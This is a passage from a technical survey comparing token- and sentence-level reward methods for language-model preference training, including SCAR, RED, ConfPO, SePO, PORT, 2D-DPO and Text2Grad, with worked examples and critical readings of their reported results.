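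Because Shapley values always add up to the total, Cao and colleagues do not need a potential for each unfinished text to prove that the best policy stays the same. But SCAR shares ABC's problem with timing. If naming Canberra adds 1 instead of subtracting 3, the Canberra answer's segments receive 0.5, 0.5 and 1. From the city onward, the Canberra answer receives 1.5 and the Sydney answer receives −0.5, a difference of 2, although their full scores differ by 4. The other 2 points of difference come from the opening words, before the policy has chosen a city.

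SCAR takes much more computation than ABC. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of segments, which is 8 for three segments but about nine quadrillion for the 53 tokens of a summary in the experiments. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the Owen value. It arranges the segments into groups and, when valuing a segment, treats every group except that segment's own as a block that is either present or absent. The number of scores grows only with the square of the number of segments.

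They also merge tokens into phrases or, in long responses, whole sentences. On one A100 GPU, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 hours with tokens as segments and 7 hours with phrases, and both versions reached similar rewards. For the same GPU time, the token version reached a lower reward than ABC, while the phrase version reached a higher one. These comparisons used only one run per method.

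### Scores for unfinished responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, redistribute the reward without attention by having the reward model score the response after every token. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the score up to token $t$, that token's reward is

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

If the score of the Australia answer fell from 0 to −3 at "Sydney" and rose to −2 at "1908", the city would receive −3 and the date +1. One pass of the reward model gives all the scores, so RED also takes little compute. Its potential is the score of the unfinished text, which depends only on the text so far, as the shaping theorem requires. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Li, Li and colleagues also prove that shaping of this kind leaves every token's advantage unchanged if the value function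 is exact, so it can help PPO only to the extent that the value function is inexact in practice.

RED's weakness is that a reward model trained on complete responses may misjudge unfinished ones. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) raises this objection to methods that score partial responses and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR has the reward model score texts with blanks, which are also unlike its training data. Cao and colleagues list SCAR's reliance on partial texts as a limitation.

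### Attention against its rivals

Both papers compare their method with ABC and ordinary PPO. The table shows the average reward on test data, with the SCAR results as Zhang reports them. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Method and task | Reward at the end | Attention | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR, film reviews | 6.86 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
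| SCAR, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.59 | 7.31 |
| RED, questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| RED, questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| RED, summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| RED, summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

Each paper's own method does best in every row, as ABC did in the paper that introduced it. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, so these margins deserve some caution. ABC also did worse than ordinary PPO in five of the seven rows, which is more worrying for the method. On questions with LLaMA 3, the policy trained with ABC scored no better than the 2.51 it had before reinforcement learning. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't fully capture the reward model's true credits and so misguide the policy.

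On dialogue, Chan and colleagues found ABC ahead of ordinary PPO by 0.77 points, while Cao and colleagues found it 0.34 behind. The disagreement is especially puzzling because Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code and the same two base models. The 0.77-point lead is an average over training and the 0.34-point deficit comes from test data after training, so both could be right if ABC learns faster but ends at a lower level. Differences in settings might also explain the disagreement.

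The methods are closer in direct judgments of their responses than in some of the reward scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's 60.3% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's dialogue responses 54.9% of the time. In the tests of RED, GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. With LLaMA, ABC won 60.5% of these comparisons and ordinary PPO won 56.5%, although PPO had the higher reward.

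Imprecise credit alone probably doesn't explain ABC's poor results. Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards, adjusting the last one to keep the total fixed, and the policy still did better than with ordinary PPO. Random errors tend to cancel out over many responses, but attention's errors will not if attention is consistently higher at certain positions, such as the final full stop.

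### A missing comparison with human marks

Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues measure rewards and response quality, but neither group tests whether attention falls on errors that people have marked. Their experiments can't settle this question because a policy can improve even if the weights miss the errors, as the even split shows.

With fairly little effort, researchers could take low-scoring answers from QA-Feedback that have one sentence marked as faulty and measure how much of the reward model's attention falls on that sentence. In the Australia answer, the faulty sentence contains 6 of the 18 words, so an even split would give it a third of the weight. The attention weights would have to give it a larger share than that, and a larger share than a simple rule that favours later tokens would. If the weights miss the errors, comparing the final layer with earlier ones on the same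 answers would show whether the choice of layer is the reason.

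## Model confidence as a guide to important tokens

Attention weights come from the reward model, but token probabilities are also available from the policy, since preference training has to compute them for every token in every training response. RLMEC took its probabilities from a separate rewriter that had the correct solution in its prompt. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the policy itself and trains only on the tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. It needs no editor, unlike *TLCR*, an earlier project that included all five ConfPO researchers and relied on edits from GPT-4.

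### Keeping the improbable tokens

ConfPO modifies SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. For a response with $T$ tokens, ConfPO first computes the average probability

$$\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and then keeps the set $S$ of tokens whose probability is at or below $\tau$. The loss for a pair is

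$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|S^w|}\sum_{t\in S^w}\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|S^l|}\sum_{t\in S^l}\log\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t}) \;-\; \gamma\Big)$$

where $\beta$ scales the two scores and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead. The selection changes during training, because the probabilities come from the model being trained. In the experiments it covered about 40% of tokens at the start and 45% to 49% at the end.

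The table applies the rule to the Australia answer with invented probabilities and one token per word. The model assigns the wrong word, "Sydney", a low probability of 0.20 in the first case and a high probability of 0.85 in the second.

| Words | Probability | Model doubts "Sydney" (average 0.79) | Model is confident (average 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (as the capital) | 0.20 or 0.85 | selected | skipped |
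| 1908 | 0.30 | selected | selected |
| chosen | 0.40 | selected | selected |
| It | 0.50 | selected | selected |
| in | 0.75 | selected | selected |
| The, as | 0.80 | skipped | selected |
| the other 11 words | 0.85 to 0.99 | skipped | skipped |

In the first case, the rule selects the error and four harmless words. In the second, it selects six harmless words and misses the error. If this is the rejected answer, training in the second case lowers the probability of a correct date and does not directly penalize the wrong city.

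### An error, a choice of words or a rare fact

The three least probable words in the first case are improbable for different reasons, which their probabilities alone can't distinguish. "Sydney" is an error, and the model has a better candidate in "Canberra". "Chosen" could as easily have been "selected" or "picked", so the probability is spread over several words with the same meaning. "1908" is correct, but few texts mention the date, so the model gives it a low probability.

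Training raises a selected token's probability if the whole response was chosen and lowers it if the response was rejected. Selecting the tokens that state a rare fact is therefore useful in a chosen response, because the policy still has something to learn there. In a rejected response, selecting them teaches the policy not to state the fact, unless the chosen response also contains it and the two effects roughly cancel. Selecting tokens where other wordings would work equally well mostly teaches style.

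ConfPO also labels at least one token "critical" in every response, even a flawless one, because at least one token's confidence is always at or below the response's average.

### Why improbable tokens move the model more

The argument for ConfPO starts from the gradient of a token's log-probability, which shows how strongly training on that token changes the model. By the chain rule, its size is

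$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \rVert}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A small probability in the denominator makes the gradient large, unless the numerator shrinks as fast. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that most tokens had small ones while a few had very large ones. Improbable tokens tended to have larger gradients. They also broke the ratio down statistically and found that more of its variation came from the denominator than from the numerator. Measuring every token's gradient directly would require a separate backward pass for each, so the probability is a substitute that takes less computation.

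The relation between probability and gradient shows where the policy would change most, but not where an annotator would object. It holds for any text, including text that nobody has judged. Yoon and colleagues also appeal to surprisal theory in psycholinguistics, which holds that unpredictable words carry more information. That is a good reason to expect important words among the improbable ones, but it does not show whether those words are right or wrong.

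The same relation means that ordinary training already concentrates on improbable tokens. In the simplest measure, the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score in the model's output layer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. In the first case above, these slopes add up to 3.83 for the whole answer and 2.85 for the five selected words, so those words account for about 74% of the total before ConfPO selects anything. Selection raises the share of "Sydney" from 21% to 28%, a modest improvement.

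The experiments are better evidence than the gradient argument. Training only on the high-confidence tokens either didn't improve the policy or made it worse, even though the policy learned to tell chosen from rejected responses by those tokens. Training on the same number of randomly selected tokens also did worse than training on all of them. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

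| Tokens used | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Random selection | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| At or below the average probability | 28.9% | 28.3% |

Low confidence identifies tokens that are useful for preference training. Training on these tokens beats training on randomly selected ones by 4 to 6 percentage points, but differs from training on every token by less than 2.

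### Small gains at almost no cost

Yoon and colleagues compared ConfPO with SimPO and other methods on four starting models. The "Base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and the "Instruct" models were the developers' finished chat models.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 27.1% | 28.9% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
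| Mistral-7B Instruct | 37.0% | 39.1% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 27.0% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 32.8% |

All eight comparisons favour ConfPO, which would be surprising if selecting tokens had no effect. But the gains on AlpacaEval 2 range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and win rates on that benchmark have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The uncertainty on Arena-Hard is unclear because the paper prints the same interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, for ConfPO on all four models, and only one of the four scores lies inside it.

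Without the adjustment for length, the win rate of Llama-3-8B Base rose much more, from 25.7% to 32.7%. Its answers also became about 50% longer, so most of that increase probably reflects the judge's bias toward long answers.

Tuning may explain part of the remaining lead. Yoon and colleagues searched 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for ConfPO, but trained SimPO with the settings from its original paper. The same concern applies to their test with DPO, because the DPO figures come from models that other researchers had trained and published. In that test, selection raised the adjusted win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama.

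The strongest point in favour of ConfPO is that it needs only an average and a comparison, with no annotator, editor, second model or extra pass through the policy. Even a one-point gain would justify so little extra work, provided that the gain is real.

### Confidence changes with training

The usefulness of a signal taken from the policy depends on how well the policy's probabilities track quality, and training can change this. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve confidence scores on six models before and after supervised fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics. Some scores came from token probabilities and others from how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied.

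For each score, the study measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved as the least confident ones were discarded. On the resulting scale, 1 means that confidence ranks answers as well as their true quality would, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. After fine-tuning, 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and score got worse and 104 got better. The change was statistically significant for 43 of those that got worse and 47 of those that got better. Whether a combination got better or worse could not be predicted from the starting model. One extra pass over the training data could lower a score's value by as much as 0.29.

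Scores based on probabilities were prone to overconfidence after fine-tuning. In one example, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning cannot, with a confidence of 0.70. The study also found that confidence depends on both an answer's quality and how closely it resembles the training data.

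The study tested scores for complete answers under supervised fine-tuning, whereas ConfPO selects single tokens during preference training, so the results don't show that ConfPO's selection deteriorates. ConfPO also compares each token only with the average of its own response, so a general rise in confidence would change the selection little. The selection could get worse if the tokens' order by confidence changed, for example if the probability of a mistake rose from 0.20 to 0.85 while that of the correct date stayed at 0.30. Given the study's results, it is unsafe to assume that this order stays equally informative throughout training.

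ConfPO's updates also change which tokens it selects. When training raises the probability of "Canberra" in the chosen response above the average, ConfPO stops pushing it up, and if it later falls below the average, ConfPO selects it again. In the rejected response, a word that training has pushed down stays below the average and remains selected. This could encourage the displacement that Razin and colleagues described, in which lowering one word's probability also lowers that of others. However, Yoon and colleagues found that ConfPO scored higher than SimPO at a given distance from the starting model, which they attribute to fewer changes to unimportant tokens.

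Yoon and colleagues don't report a version that selects the important tokens before training and keeps them fixed. Comparing it with the version that updates the selection as the model's probabilities change would show whether updating helps or harms.

### Comparing two models instead

A word's raw probability reflects both how hard the word is to predict and how good it is. Subtracting one model's log-probability from another's can remove much of the effect of difficulty. If only one of the models has had preference training, a free choice of wording should be about equally improbable for both, so the difference should be close to zero. The table shows this with invented numbers for the confidently wrong model.

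| Word | Before preference training | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (as the capital) | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| chosen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1908 | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.10 |

"Sydney" now has the lowest value even though it has the highest probability. This works only if preference training has taught the second model to assign a lower probability to "Sydney". If no training pair covered the subject, the log-ratio may also be near zero.

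Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use this difference to choose tokens. Their method, SePO, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, then train a copy of it with DPO on the preference data. The copy is called the oracle.
2. Score every token in the dataset by the logarithm of its probability under the oracle divided by its probability under the small model from before DPO.
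3. Train the policy on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one.

The loss in the third step has the same form as ConfPO's loss without the margin, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose tokens. SePO's scores are the DPO log-ratios from the opening section and rest on the same assumption about how to divide a response's reward. But the oracle is frozen before the policy trains, so the policy's changing confidence can't affect the selection.

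Selecting a fixed 30% of tokens is a weakness when a response has only one mistake. In the 18-word Australia answer, 30% is about five words, so even a perfect ranking would select four harmless words along with "Sydney". Yang and colleagues chose to select tokens partly because GPT-4 put 80% of the reward in chosen responses on about 36% of the tokens when it assigned rewards to individual tokens. That figure describes the average response, and a response with one wrong word may be very different.

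An oracle with about 1 billion parameters was enough to choose tokens for policies of up to 13 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, SePO had the best length-adjusted win rate for all five policies, beating the next best method by 0.5 to 1.5 points. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SePO reached 17.5%, SimPO 16.4% and DPO 13.7%. In mathematics and coding, however, SePO beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

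Other results cast doubt on whether selecting tokens produced SePO's lead over SimPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SePO's win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half, then stayed at around 14.7% with more. SimPO's 13.6% is lower than all of these figures except the first. If SePO does about as well with nearly all the tokens as with half, the extra tokens neither help nor hurt much, and something else in the set-up probably explains its lead.

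Token selection seems more valuable when the data are poor. Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on an older Anthropic dataset with weaker responses. Before this training, the model's Arena-Hard win rate was 12.0%. DPO lowered it to 10.6% and SimPO to 11.4%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%.

Training with a bad oracle can make a policy worse. This happened to the smallest Llama policy when the oracle had learned from less than 40% of the data, and for the larger policies the thresholds were 50% and 70%. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy also had a win rate 9 points lower with a 70-million-parameter oracle than with a 1.4-billion-parameter one, because the smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores. SePO therefore takes more work than ConfPO, since a developer has to train a good small model and run it over the whole dataset.

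Two related methods vary the comparison. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) compares the current policy with a reference model, which saves training an oracle but brings back a signal that moves with the policy. *TIS-DPO* (2024) trains two models for the purpose, one to favour high-reward tokens and one to favour low-reward ones. It takes the log-ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, cuts it off at a lower and an upper limit, and turns the result $c_t$ into a weight:

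$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu c_t}$$

Here $k$ and $\mu$ set the scale. The limits keep a few extreme tokens from dominating training. Tokens with mid-range scores still have some influence, whereas SePO drops them.

### Weights on tokens, verdicts on responses

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenRatio* that such methods are less fine-grained than they look. *TIS-DPO* assigns weights to tokens, but its loss still sums over the tokens in each response and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the two totals. It distributes a preference between responses across their tokens without modelling a preference between tokens. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss ConfPO or SePO, but the objection applies to both, since their losses also compare one number per response.

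Their alternative, TBPO, assumes a Bradley–Terry model at each position. If $s_t$ is the text before position $t$ and $S(s_t, y_t)$ is a score for the next token, then

$$P(y_t^w \succ y_t^l) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_t^w) - S(s_t^l, y_t^l)\big)$$

The two tokens usually follow different texts, so TBPO corrects for the possibility that one text was already better. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training a sufficiently flexible model recovers the best policy under this assumption.

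TBPO depends mostly on the assumption that a verdict on a whole response is also a preference at every position, whether or not the tokens there had anything to do with it. The data still contain only these overall verdicts, which Skalse and colleagues showed can't determine the rewards of single tokens. TBPO also defines the probability that a whole text wins as the product of the probabilities at each position. In a pair that differs only in "Canberra" and "Sydney", the five shared opening words each contribute one half, so the product is down to 3% before the cities appear, even if every annotator would prefer Canberra. Nguyen and colleagues call TBPO a surrogate, and it is better to judge it by its results.

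On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 66.2 with DPO, 66.8 with TIS-DPO and 70.5 with the better version of TBPO. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding averages were 59.3, 59.7 and 61.0. These results suggest that the form of the loss can matter at least as much as the choice of token weights.

### Confidence as a warning about the label

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token probabilities to protect training from wrong preference labels. An annotator may prefer the worse response by mistake, and DPO then pushes every token in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues derive a weight that limits the damage:

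$$w^* \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' log-ratios at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A token with a large gradient gets less weight when its label is doubtful. ConfPO selects improbable tokens precisely because their gradients are large. Both can be right, since a token that moves the model a lot is valuable if the label is correct and harmful if it isn't.

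Neither $\eta$ nor the gradient is cheap to obtain, so PORT estimates the weight from ranks. It collects the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch and computes the fraction that lie below each one. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are these ranks for the chosen and rejected tokens at position $t$, the weight is

$$w_t = \gamma \exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

A label is suspect when the rejected token ranks far above the chosen one. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for about a fifth of that quantity's variation.

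Suppose "Sydney" ranks at 0.80 and "Canberra" at 0.10. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weight at that position is 1.22, compared with 1.5 for tokens of equal rank. If someone had accidentally marked the Sydney answer as better, and the model correctly ranked "Canberra" at 0.80 and "Sydney" at 0.10, the weight would again be 1.22. PORT can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correct label that contradicts a confidently wrong model, so it reduces the weight in both cases.

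Some evidence supports this trust in the model's confidence. In a sample of 128 pairs, Zhu and colleagues compared the pairs where the untrained policy already ranked the chosen response clearly higher with those where it did not. A separate reward model agreed with the labels for 83% of the first group and 59% of the second. But this evidence covers only whole responses. At the token level, PORT compares words that share a position, and the sixth words of two independently written answers, for example, are often unrelated.

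To test PORT, Zhu and colleagues reversed some of the labels in two datasets. The win rates below are against the model before preference training, with GPT-4 as judge. The safety figures are the percentage of responses to 100 risky prompts that a classifier labeled safe.

| Test | Reversed labels | DPO | Best rival | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, LLaMA2-7B | 30% | 56.8 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
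| Win rate, Qwen3-4B | 30% | 46.3 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Safe responses | 20% | 45 | 54 | 56 |
| Safe responses | 30% | 42 | 53 | 55 |
| Safe responses | 40% | 38 | 48 | 53 |

PORT was clearly more robust than DPO and lost little as the noise increased. Its lead over the best rival is less certain, because a difference of two to five safe responses on only 100 prompts could easily be chance. The classifier also accepts low-quality responses. In one example, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by the river and push her in. PORT's policy responds with a rambling account of Mother's Day, which the classifier labels harmless.

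It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from treating tokens differently. The ranks lie between 0 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, and PORT gives every token more weight than ordinary DPO does. Multiplying all the weights by $\gamma = 1.5$ has the same effect as raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.15, but Zhu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every DPO-based method. When they tuned the settings, changing $\gamma$ affected the validation score far more than changing $\rho$, which controls the differences between tokens. Running DPO with $\beta = 0.15$ would separate the effect of larger weights from the effect of treating tokens differently.

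The noise tests reverse whole labels, so they don't measure whether PORT can find a wrong sentence in a good response, the problem Zhu and colleagues begin with. The baselines also all work on whole pairs, so PORT isn't compared with any token-level method such as TIS-DPO.

### What a selected token tells a reader

A developer can easily see which tokens ConfPO or SePO selected for the update and check the rule behind each selection. ConfPO selected "Sydney" and "1908" because their confidence scores, 0.20 and 0.30, are below 0.79. These comparisons don't show whether either word was wrong, or why. SePO's score is slightly more informative, because a low value means that preference training made a small model less likely to produce the word in that context. It still doesn't distinguish a false statement from an unpopular style. A low weight in PORT means only that the model and the label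 disagree.

None of these papers compares its selected tokens with words that people marked as wrong. Researchers could easily do this by calculating what percentage of the hallucinated words that annotators corrected for RLHF-V have a probability at or below the average for their response. ConfPO selects about 40% of all tokens, so a result near 40% would mean that selecting low-confidence tokens is no better than chance at finding errors. Researchers could test SePO's log-ratios in the same way, using them to select the same number of tokens. The corrections from onPanda would be less suitable, because its annotators saw each token's probability as a colour while they looked for errors.

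## Scores for each sentence from a language model judge

Li and colleagues argued that signals such as attention weights and token probabilities are noisy and hard to interpret, and proposed 2D-DPO to address this. A strong language model scores each sentence of a response on named criteria, and these scores weight the DPO loss. The two dimensions in the name are the sentences and the criteria.

### How GPT-4o scores a sentence

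The dataset for this method, HelpSteer-2D, builds on an existing set of responses called HelpSteer2. A program splits each response into sentences, with special rules for code and tables. Li and colleagues chose sentences because longer segments would be too coarse and shorter ones too hard to judge. GPT-4o then scores each sentence from 0 to 4 on five aspects:

- **Helpfulness.** The sentence serves the user's request.
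- **Correctness.** It contains nothing false, misleading or invented.
- **Safety.** It gets 4 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, with nothing in between.
- **Completeness.** The score measures how much of the request the response has fulfilled up to this point, so it can rise from one sentence to the next but never fall.
- **Clarity.** The sentence is clear and adds no repetition. This score tends to fall as a response gets longer.

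Each aspect has its own prompt, so that one score doesn't influence another. Every prompt contains both responses, and GPT-4o writes a short comment on each sentence before scoring it.

The table shows invented scores for the Australia pair. The last column combines them using the paper's weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Sentence | Helpful | Correct | Safe | Complete | Clear | Combined |
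|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra answer, first | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Canberra answer, second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Sydney answer, first | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Sydney answer, second | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |

### From scores to a loss

Ordinary DPO compares two whole responses once. 2D-DPO makes several smaller comparisons, matching the best sentence of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on until the shorter response runs out of sentences. If $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the sentences in comparison $k$, and $r^w_k$ and $r^l_k$ are their scores, the loss is

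$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\, r^w_k \sum_{t \in w_k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})} \;-\; \beta\, r^l_k \sum_{t \in l_k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})}\Big)$$

Li and colleagues print code that divides each score by 4 and adds 1, so that all scores lie between 1 and 2. The code then divides each result by the average for the response and multiplies it by $\beta = 0.2$, which keeps the average multiplier at 0.2. For the Sydney answer, the scores become 1.2 and 1.8, with an average of 1.5, so the multipliers are $0.2 \times 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.16$ and $0.2 \times 1.8 / 1.5 = 0.24$. For the Canberra answer, both multipliers are about 0.20.

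| Comparison | Chosen sentence | Rejected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First | It was chosen in 1908 … (0.20) | The capital of Australia is Sydney. (0.16) |
| Second | The capital of Australia is Canberra. (0.20) | It was chosen in 1908 … (0.24) |

At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so both comparisons have a loss of 0.693 and equal weight in the update. The multipliers then set how strongly the update affects each sentence. In the rejected answer, the true sentence wrongly gets the larger multiplier, so training pushes down the probability of each of its words one and a half times as strongly as that of each word in the false sentence. Ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$ would treat the two sentences alike.

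The same thing would happen with real scores, because the formula multiplies the push on a rejected sentence by its quality, so better sentences receive more. Li and colleagues write the opposite, that the better parts of a rejected response receive less optimization. Reversing the scores beforehand can't explain the mismatch, because the code picks the rejected sentences with the lowest scores, and after a reversal those would be the best ones. Using 4 minus the score as the weight for rejected sentences would swap 0.16 and 0.24. When the rejected response is longer, the selection step does protect its best sentences by dropping them. Here both answers have two sentences, so it drops none.

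The matching is also weak because it goes by rank rather than by subject, so the sentence that names Canberra is never paired with the one that names Sydney. The second Canberra sentence ranks first only because completeness accumulates. The printed code also finds sentence boundaries by looking for changes in the scores, so it treats two neighbouring sentences with identical scores as one.

### Gains within the margin of error

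Li and colleagues further trained two finished chat models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared 2D-DPO with other methods on the same prompts and responses. The table gives win rates in percent. The AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for length, and the Arena-Hard rates have 95% intervals.

| Training | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 |
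|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 29.4 (27.6 to 31.3) | 25.9 (24.0 to 28.1) | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8 (27.4 to 32.0) | 26.7 (24.4 to 28.5) | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| Sentence scores, all five aspects | 30.3 (28.4 to 32.7) | 27.0 (25.1 to 29.0) | 31.5 | 32.1 |

On Arena-Hard, the full 2D-DPO method leads DPO by 0.9 and 1.1 points, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. Using five aspects instead of one adds at most half a point on either benchmark. The lead for Qwen2 on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, at 2.4 points, but DPO had lowered that model's score, and 2D-DPO ended only 0.8 points above the untrained model.

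2D-DPO had the highest score on every benchmark for every model. The final version of the paper adds a Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. On Arena-Hard, this model scored 6.9% with 2D-DPO and 3.7% with DPO, and the intervals don't overlap. This is the clearest result in the paper, and Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that chat models which have already had preference training have less room to improve. But the comparison didn't include a version that scored only helpfulness, so it can't separate the effect of scoring each sentence from the effect of scoring five aspects.

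The choice of $\beta$ affects the score about as much as the choice of method. Qwen2 trained with 2D-DPO scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard with $\beta = 0.2$, but between 27.4% and 29.2% with 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, which is below the 29.4% it scored with DPO. The comparison between methods used 0.2 for all of them, which was the best of these values for 2D-DPO but may not have been the best for DPO.

It is also unclear which part of 2D-DPO helps. No experiment removes the weights, the selection or the matching separately, and since the weights on rejected sentences are reversed, the gain probably comes from something else. Part of it may come from GPT-4o's knowledge, because 2D-DPO learns from GPT-4o's scores for every sentence, while DPO learns only which response is better. Running DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4o's total scores would show how much the division into sentences adds.

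### The charge against proxies

The comparison leaves out methods based on attention (ABC) and edits (RLMEC and BMC), so it can't show that judged scores beat either. Li and colleagues acknowledge the omission and attribute it to a lack of open-source code and time. The comparison includes only one of the criticized works, TDPO, which scored 25.9% and 23.4% on Arena-Hard with the two chat models, well below 2D-DPO. TDPO limits how far the policy may drift from the reference model at each token, but it doesn't estimate which tokens were good or bad.

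Results published elsewhere don't suggest that edits do worse than sentence scores. On AlpacaEval 2, BMC beat DPO by 6.4 points and 2D-DPO's largest lead was 2.8 points, though the two studies used different data.

Li and colleagues examined noise directly in only one example in their paper, an answer to a question about the speed of two computer chips. They coloured its words by DPO's log-ratios and found high values on some bad words and low values on some good ones, while a reward model trained on HelpSteer-2D separated the sentences better. In an earlier example from Rafailov and colleagues, the log-ratios did identify the planted errors. Two conflicting examples are not enough to establish how noisy the signal usually is.

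### How far people agreed with the scores

To check the judge, Li and colleagues had five people review its scores for 500 items. A score counted as wrong if at least three of the five rejected it. By this standard, the scores were right 94.9% of the time for correctness, 91.1% for clarity, 87.3% for helpfulness, 84.7% for completeness and 99.4% for safety.

The safety figure is not very informative because about 99% of sentences had the top score, so a judge that called everything safe would have done almost as well. The correctness figure is more impressive because only about 72% of sentences scored 4.

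The majority rule can also make the scores look more widely accepted than they are. If each reviewer independently rejected 30% of the scores, three or more would reject the same score only 16% of the time, and the reported accuracy would be 84%. Most importantly, the reviewers judged existing scores instead of assigning their own, so someone who would have given a sentence a 3 may well accept a 4.

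### Critiques and marked spans

A correctness score of 0 for "The capital of Australia is Sydney." leaves the reader to find the wrong word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, let the judge choose the span itself and explain the choice:

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the good and poor phrases that the critique supports.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce the critique and the phrases. It serves as the reward model.
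3. Every token in a good phrase earns +1, every token in a poor one −1, and all others 0. PPO trains the policy on these rewards.

For the Australia answer, the critique might fault the city and praise the explanation. Counting one token per word, "Sydney" would then score −1 and "a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne" +6. The total is positive because a long phrase adds more than a short one, regardless of its importance. Writing "Canberra" would still raise the total, so training would favor correcting the city, but only weakly.

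Wang and colleagues compared this method with PPO using one reward per response. They also tried a version in which GPT-4o marked the phrases without reasoning first.

| Task | PPO, one reward | Marks without reasoning | Marks with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
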